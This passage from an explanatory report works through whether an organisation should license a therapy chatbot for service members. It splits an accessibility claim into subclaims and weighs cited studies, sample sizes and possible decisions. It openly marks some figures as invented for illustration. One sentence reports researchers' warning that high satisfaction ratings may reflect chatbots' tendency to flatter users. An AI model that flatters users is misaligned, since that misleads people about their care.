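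Assessors may find it easier to agree on a conclusion than on the reasons for it. In all four reviews whose verdicts are given above, METR and Anthropic agreed that catastrophic risk was low but disagreed about how well the evidence established this. In the latest, they also disagreed about whether the models might have crossed a threshold. METR had read Anthropic's argument before reaching its verdicts, and in the first two reviews it had also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, so their agreement is not a test of independent judgement.

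The most direct figures on agreement between assessors are in the previous section, where two safety experts scored AI-generated defeaters and often disagreed. This is a reason not to assume that competent assessors will agree, but it does not show how often they agree on whole assurance cases. To measure that, researchers would have to give several assessors the same case and the same access, and record each assessor's verdict on every step before they confer.

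## The chatbot case worked through from start to finish

The organisation considering the therapy chatbot still has to decide whether to license it. The developer's file contains three results discussed earlier: the avatar vote from the Alan Turing Institute's example, and the friendliness ratings and session results, both invented for illustration. In the session results, eight of the 20 screen-reader users could not finish. The developer has not explained how friendliness improves access or tested different avatars.

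### From the file to a verdict

| Step | Output for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| State the claim | C2 becomes A1 (use), A2 (cost and waiting), A3 (reach) and A4 (stigma), and all four must hold. Clinical benefit becomes a separate claim |
| State the evidence | Three measured claims: the vote, the rating with its turnout, and the session results |
| Test relevance | The session results bear on A1 and the turnout on A3. The vote and the rating bear on nothing without a warrant |
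| Check validity | Finishing a session is a direct measure of use. Friendliness is not a measure of access |
| Judge sufficiency | The file shows a problem for screen-reader users but establishes none of the subclaims |
| Combine | C2 gets the lowest grade among its subclaims, because it needs all of them |
| Judge reasonableness | The session results could justify more testing, but not a licence |
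| Look for defeaters | One strong doubt about each subclaim |
| Decide | Ask for named evidence |

Working through the steps exposes a flaw in A1, which requires at least 90% of disabled service members, taken together, to finish a session. If screen-reader users make up less than about 19% of the disabled group and the other disabled users finish 97% of the time, A1 could be true even though 40% of screen-reader users fail. The organisation should therefore apply the 90% threshold separately to people with visual, hearing, motor and cognitive impairments, and to screen-reader users within the first group. Changing a claim after seeing a result is normally suspect, but this change makes the claim harder to meet. The organisation should tell the developer about the change before the retest.

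The next table gives the verdict on each subclaim.

| | A1 (use) | A2 (cost and waiting) | A3 (reach) | A4 (stigma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence offered | 380 of 400 users finished, but only 12 of 20 screen-reader users | None | 40 of 200 people tried the chatbot | The vote for Lisa and the 4.3 rating |
| Relevant? | Yes | Nothing to judge | Yes, slightly against the claim | Not without a warrant |
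| Sufficient? | Only to show that screen-reader users have a problem | No | No, since there were no comparison bases | No |
| Reasonable to rely on? | Yes, as a reason to repair and retest | No | Only as a reason to ask why 160 people stayed away | No |
| Strongest doubt | Other assistive software may fail too | Waiting times may leave out people who never got a login | The users might have found support anyway | Service members may fear that commanders will read the transcripts |
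| Evidence to request | A retest with enough people in each group | Request and booking records from the same bases | A rollout in random order | A joint offer of chatbot and therapist, under the real privacy terms |

### A study of what soldiers tell a virtual interviewer

The developer might support A4 with the study that the Alan Turing Institute cites as an example of this technology. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) asked members of the US National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan about three symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Each person answered three times: on the official health form, which goes on their military record; on an anonymous computer version; and in a spoken interview with a virtual human on a screen. The virtual human nodded, asked follow-up questions and expressed sympathy. A second study,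 of serving and former members of the forces, did not use the official form.

| | People analysed | Official form | Anonymous form | Virtual interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 24 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Second study | 126 | Not used | 1.05 | 1.21 |

The figures are the average number of symptoms reported, out of three. In the first study, the interviewer and the forms used different wording, which might explain some of the gap. The second study used the same wording for both, and the gap shrank. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The gap was much clearer among people with milder symptoms, who reported 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form. People with more severe symptoms reported about the same number either way.

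Lucas and colleagues think the interviewer did better than an equally anonymous form because it built rapport. That is plausible, but they acknowledge two other explanations. Everyone completed the form before the interview, and people could answer the interviewer in their own words but could only tick "yes" or "no" on the form.

For A4, the study is evidence that some service members tell a sympathetic machine more than they tell a form. It doesn't show that they would choose to start the conversation, because the researchers had already brought them into the room. It also didn't compare a friendly interviewer with a plain one. The researchers promised that nobody outside the team would see the recordings, a promise that might not hold for a chatbot licensed by a military employer.

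### A chatbot that increased referrals

A 2024 study by Habicht and colleagues measured access more directly. It examined Limbic, a chatbot that helps people refer themselves to the UK's NHS Talking Therapies. *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024), an independent commentary, reports the main results. The study covered nearly 130,000 patients. Self-referrals rose by 15% in services that introduced Limbic and by 6% in services that used a standard web form, so Limbic services received about 8% more referrals than they would have if theirs had also risen by 6%. With Limbic, referrals rose by 29% among people from ethnic minorities and by 179% among non-binary people, though the 179% increase may represent few people because the group is small.

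This is a better model for testing A3 than any friendliness survey because it counts people who sought help and has a comparison group. But Limbic does not give therapy. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, a separate study of the tool, describes how it collects contact details and symptoms for a referral before a human therapist takes over. The people it brought in were therefore willing to ask for a human therapist, while C2 is about people who are not. That study also discloses that some of its authors developed and sold the tool, so a buyer should ask who produced any results about it.

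The Limbic results are weaker evidence about stigma than they might seem. Some patients said that the absence of a human reduced stigma, but Sin points out that the ordinary web form had no human either. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot's encouragement stopped people from abandoning a long list of questions. Sin also asks what happened after the referrals. If the number of therapists stayed the same, more referrals could mean longer waits.

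### Who uses chatbots for mental health

More recent surveys give reason to doubt that heavy use means reaching many people. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025 for *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026). About 35% used AI for mental health support at least once in a typical week.

| Respondents | Number | Used AI for mental health at least weekly |
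|---|---|---|
| Had seen a mental health professional, now or in the past | 1,267 | 511 (40%) |
| Had never seen one | 538 | 127 (24%) |

Some people who have never seen a professional don't need one, but the pattern remained after Ueda and colleagues adjusted for current symptoms and for characteristics such as age and income. The odds of using AI were 2.14 times as high for people currently seeing a professional as for people who never had. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found something similar among 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. About 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and the odds of having done so were 1.89 times as high for those who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician as for those who had not.

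So a developer who reports thousands of users has not shown that those users lacked care before. The surveys also don't show that chatbots fail to reach such people, since 127 respondents in Ueda and colleagues' survey used AI and had never seen a professional. Neither survey was about the military, and both covered AI chatbots in general, not one designed for therapy.

Chatbots may also replace care that people already have. In Ueda and colleagues' survey, 28% of the AI users who had ever seen a professional said they now did so less often, and 14% said more often. The organisation should therefore count lost therapy appointments as well as new chatbot users.

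User satisfaction is no better as evidence here than it was for the avatar. McBain and colleagues report that 92% of the users they surveyed found the chatbot's advice at least somewhat helpful, but they warn that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter people.

### Who the trials leave out

A clinical trial that a developer offers as evidence of access may not support the claim, because many trials admit only people who already have access. According to *An assessment of the informativeness of clinical trials in digital mental health*, most of the trials it assessed required participants to have their own internet access, and most of those in high-income countries excluded people who did not speak English. *Adapting depression collaborative care models to increase uptake* describes a trial that required US veterans to have internet access, a telephone and email, and to be able to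 read English on a screen. A blind veteran might have been ineligible, so even a perfect completion rate would not have supported A1.

Some trials also exclude people with the conditions that matter most after deployment. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* lists a small trial of a chatbot for teenagers that excluded anyone with a history of PTSD. There may be good safety reasons for this, but the buyer can't assume the results apply to the people left out.

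Published reports often don't make clear who took part. *Who gets included?*, a review of 57 randomised trials of digital or remote mental health care, found that researchers always reported age and gender but often omitted ethnicity, occupation and place of residence. It also found limited evidence that running trials remotely brings in underserved groups. The organisation should ask for the exclusion criteria and how many people were turned away under each.

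A good accessibility score may cover only some of these obstacles. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* gave popular therapy chatbots generally high scores because they were free, easy to use, available on phones and could converse in English and Spanish. But the chatbots' answers were usually above a sixth-grade reading level, which could be a serious barrier for some of the people A1 covers.

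The next table shows which subclaims this research bears on.

| Source | A1 (use) | A2 (cost and waiting) | A3 (reach) | A4 (stigma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues | No | No | No | Partly: disclosure, but not the decision to start |
| Habicht and colleagues, as reported by Sin | No | No | Partly: more people asked for help, but from human therapists | Weakly |
| Ueda and colleagues | No | No | Yes, as a reason for doubt | No |
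| McBain and colleagues | No | No | Yes, as a reason for doubt | Weakly: 63% of users had told nobody |
| *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* | Partly: ease of use and reading level | Partly: cost | No | No |

The organisation first asked why it should license the chatbot instead of paying for talk therapy, and to answer that it also needs evidence of clinical benefit. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) examines 14 reviews and reports signs of short-term benefit, but finds the evidence on symptoms inconclusive, partly because few studies compared chatbots with traditional therapy. Individual products may do better. *Digital Mental Health Post COVID-19* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot called Therabot moderately improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders.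 A different chatbot, for people returning from deployment, would need its own trial.

### The evidence to request

The organisation should start with the studies that are cheap and could end the review early.

**A1 (use).** The developer repairs the login and retests it with at least 63 people in each impairment group, and another 63 who use screen readers. No more than two people in any group may fail to finish. By the earlier rule for counting failures, this would support a completion rate of at least 90% in each group. A chatbot that 95% of a group can use would fail this test more often than not, so a developer who expects that rate should recruit more people. If too few screen-reader users are on active duty, the developer could recruit veterans and support a sideclaim that the results carry over to active-duty users.

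**A2 (cost and waiting).** The organisation already has the therapists' booking records. It needs matching records for at least 126 chatbot requests, with no more than two people waiting over 24 hours to start. The clinics should record the requests, because the app has no record of anyone without a login.

**A4 (stigma).** Researchers make the joint offer that A4 describes. If 45% of people start a chatbot session within a month and 5% book a therapist, a study of about 270 people would have an 80% chance of showing that the true difference is above the 30 points A4 requires.

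**A3 (reach).** The random-order rollout suggested earlier takes longest, because each comparison between bases lasts six months. The organisation must first decide what counts as support. If opening the app once is enough, people who open it only out of curiosity could make A3 true. *Digital Mental Health Post COVID-19* describes low user retention as a persistent problem, so the organisation might require three completed sessions.

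It also needs a baseline. *The peer-led Honest, Open, Proud program* cites an estimate that two-thirds of service members with mental health problems do not seek help, and *Stigma and Access to Mental Healthcare Among US Veterans* reports that only 27% of US veterans who screen positive receive care. Neither figure applies directly to A3, which covers only people who have declined a therapist.

Suppose 15% of these people get support without the chatbot and 35% with it. If the organisation could randomise individuals, about 280 in each group would give an 80% chance of showing that the difference exceeds A3's threshold of ten points. But people at one base share clinics and commanders, so their results tend to be alike and each person adds less information. Statisticians multiply the sample size by a *design effect*:

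```
design effect  =  1 + (m − 1) × ICC

m    =  people studied at each base
ICC  =  how alike people at one base are
        (0 = no more than strangers, 1 = identical)
```

With 50 people at each base and an ICC of 0.02, the design effect is 1.98, so the study needs about 550 people in each group. That means 12 bases with the chatbot and 12 without, allowing for a few dropouts. If the true difference were 15 points instead of 20, the study would need nearly four times as many people. An organisation with only six bases can't run this study, and would have to either accept a weaker claim about reach or record that the effect is unknown.

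### If the developer supplies the missing warrant

Suppose the developer now supplies the warrant about stigma. Research supports its first part, that stigma keeps service members from seeking help. *The peer-led Honest, Open, Proud program* cites a review in which more than 40% of service members worried, for example, that they would seem weak or that officers would treat them differently.

The second part, that a friendly avatar reduces stigma, is less certain for people who mainly fear their commanders. According to *Alcohol Use and Operational Readiness in the U.S. Active-duty Military*, about 44% of military personnel worry that leaders would treat them differently if they sought mental health care, and worry about their careers is the strongest predictor of reluctance to seek it. Changing who can read the transcripts might help people with these worries more than changing the avatar.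 Lucas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which soldiers who answered the health form anonymously reported two to four times as many symptoms. But those soldiers had volunteered to answer anonymously, and their own smaller study found no significant difference between the anonymous and non-anonymous forms.

The developer could also cite *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, a US survey in which distressed people who wanted to avoid the label of mental illness were more likely to use a chatbot. This supports the use of chatbots in general, but it doesn't show that Lisa attracts more people than a plain avatar would.

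The organisation can test that by extending the A4 study to show Lisa on half of the invitations and a plain avatar on the other half, so that people see the avatar before deciding whether to start a session. With about 385 people in each half, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share who start one.

| | No warrant | Warrant stated | Experiment supports the warrant |
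|---|---|---|---|
| Are the ratings relevant to A4? | Not shown | Possibly | Yes |
| Are they sufficient for A4? | No | No | No, but the experiment itself may be |
| Verdict on C2 | Not accepted | Not accepted | Not accepted until A1, A2 and A3 also hold |
| Next request about stigma | The missing reasoning | The avatar experiment | None, if the chatbot also passes the joint-offer test |

Stating the warrant therefore changes what the organisation asks for, but barely changes its confidence in C2. Suppose the repaired login gives the assessor 90% confidence in A1, and the other three subclaims start at 50%. Suppose also that the assessor sees a 50% chance that the avatar would be the obstacle if A4 were false. With the likelihoods given earlier, the ratings then raise confidence in A4 from 50% to 62%. If the four subclaims are independent, confidence in C2 rises from 11% to 14%.

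### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it is right | For the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The evidence supports every subclaim for the version on sale, and no remaining doubt could change the decision | Only after all the requested studies succeed |
| Accept a narrower claim | The evidence supports a smaller claim, the organisation limits the use to match, and the people left out have another route to care | Possible if the login repair fails but the chatbot passes the other tests: the claim and the licence would exclude screen-reader users |
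| Ask for named evidence | A specific and affordable result could change the decision | Right now, because the login may be easy to repair and nobody has tested A2, A3 or A4 |
| Reject | The evidence contradicts the claim and the developer cannot repair the system, or the developer withholds evidence that it has | Right if most people who avoid therapists also refuse the chatbot, or if the developer will not release its login records |

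The organisation could already accept that most service members who do not use screen readers can finish a session, since 368 of 380 did. But this claim is too narrow to justify a licence, because it covers only people who tried the chatbot and does not establish whether they needed it.

Some people will go without support while the organisation gathers evidence. Parks quotes a patient who says that the alternative to AI therapy is "to receive nothing". This is a good argument for quick tests and an early pilot, but a weaker one for skipping the tests, since a chatbot that people can't open doesn't help them. The random rollout is a reasonable compromise, because half of the bases get the chatbot while the organisation learns whether it works.

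### The decision record

The assessor then writes a record short enough for senior managers to read in full.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | C2: the chatbot is an accessible alternative for service members who do not wish to speak with a human therapist. We read "accessible" as A1 to A4 |
| System | Version 3, with the military login |
| Evidence | Avatar vote; ratings from 40 of 200 people invited; session results for 400 users |
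| Decision | We do not accept C2 or license the chatbot for general use. We ask for the evidence below |
| Main reasons | Eight of 20 screen-reader users could not finish a session. The file has no evidence on cost or waiting. The ratings do not show that the chatbot reaches people who avoid therapists |
| First requests | Login repair and retest (A1); request and booking records from a small trial (A2) |
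| Later requests | If A1 and A2 hold: the joint offer (A4) and a supervised rollout at 24 bases in random order (A3) |
| Conditions for the trial and rollout | We must first accept the separate safety claim about crisis messages. Therapists and a telephone line stay open to everyone |
| What we did not check | We read the developer's file but did not contact the 160 people who never tried the chatbot |
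| Open doubts | Commanders' access to transcripts; network failures at remote bases |
| What would change our mind | For C2: all four subclaims meet their thresholds. Against: A1 fails again, or fewer people start the chatbot than book a therapist |
| Retest when | The developer changes the model, login or safeguards; anyone changes the privacy terms; therapist waits fall to within two weeks of the chatbot's; new groups of users join; a serious incident occurs |
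| Expiry | Twelve months from signature, even if nothing has changed |
| Signature | Assessor's name, date, financial interests, and any disagreement among the reviewers |
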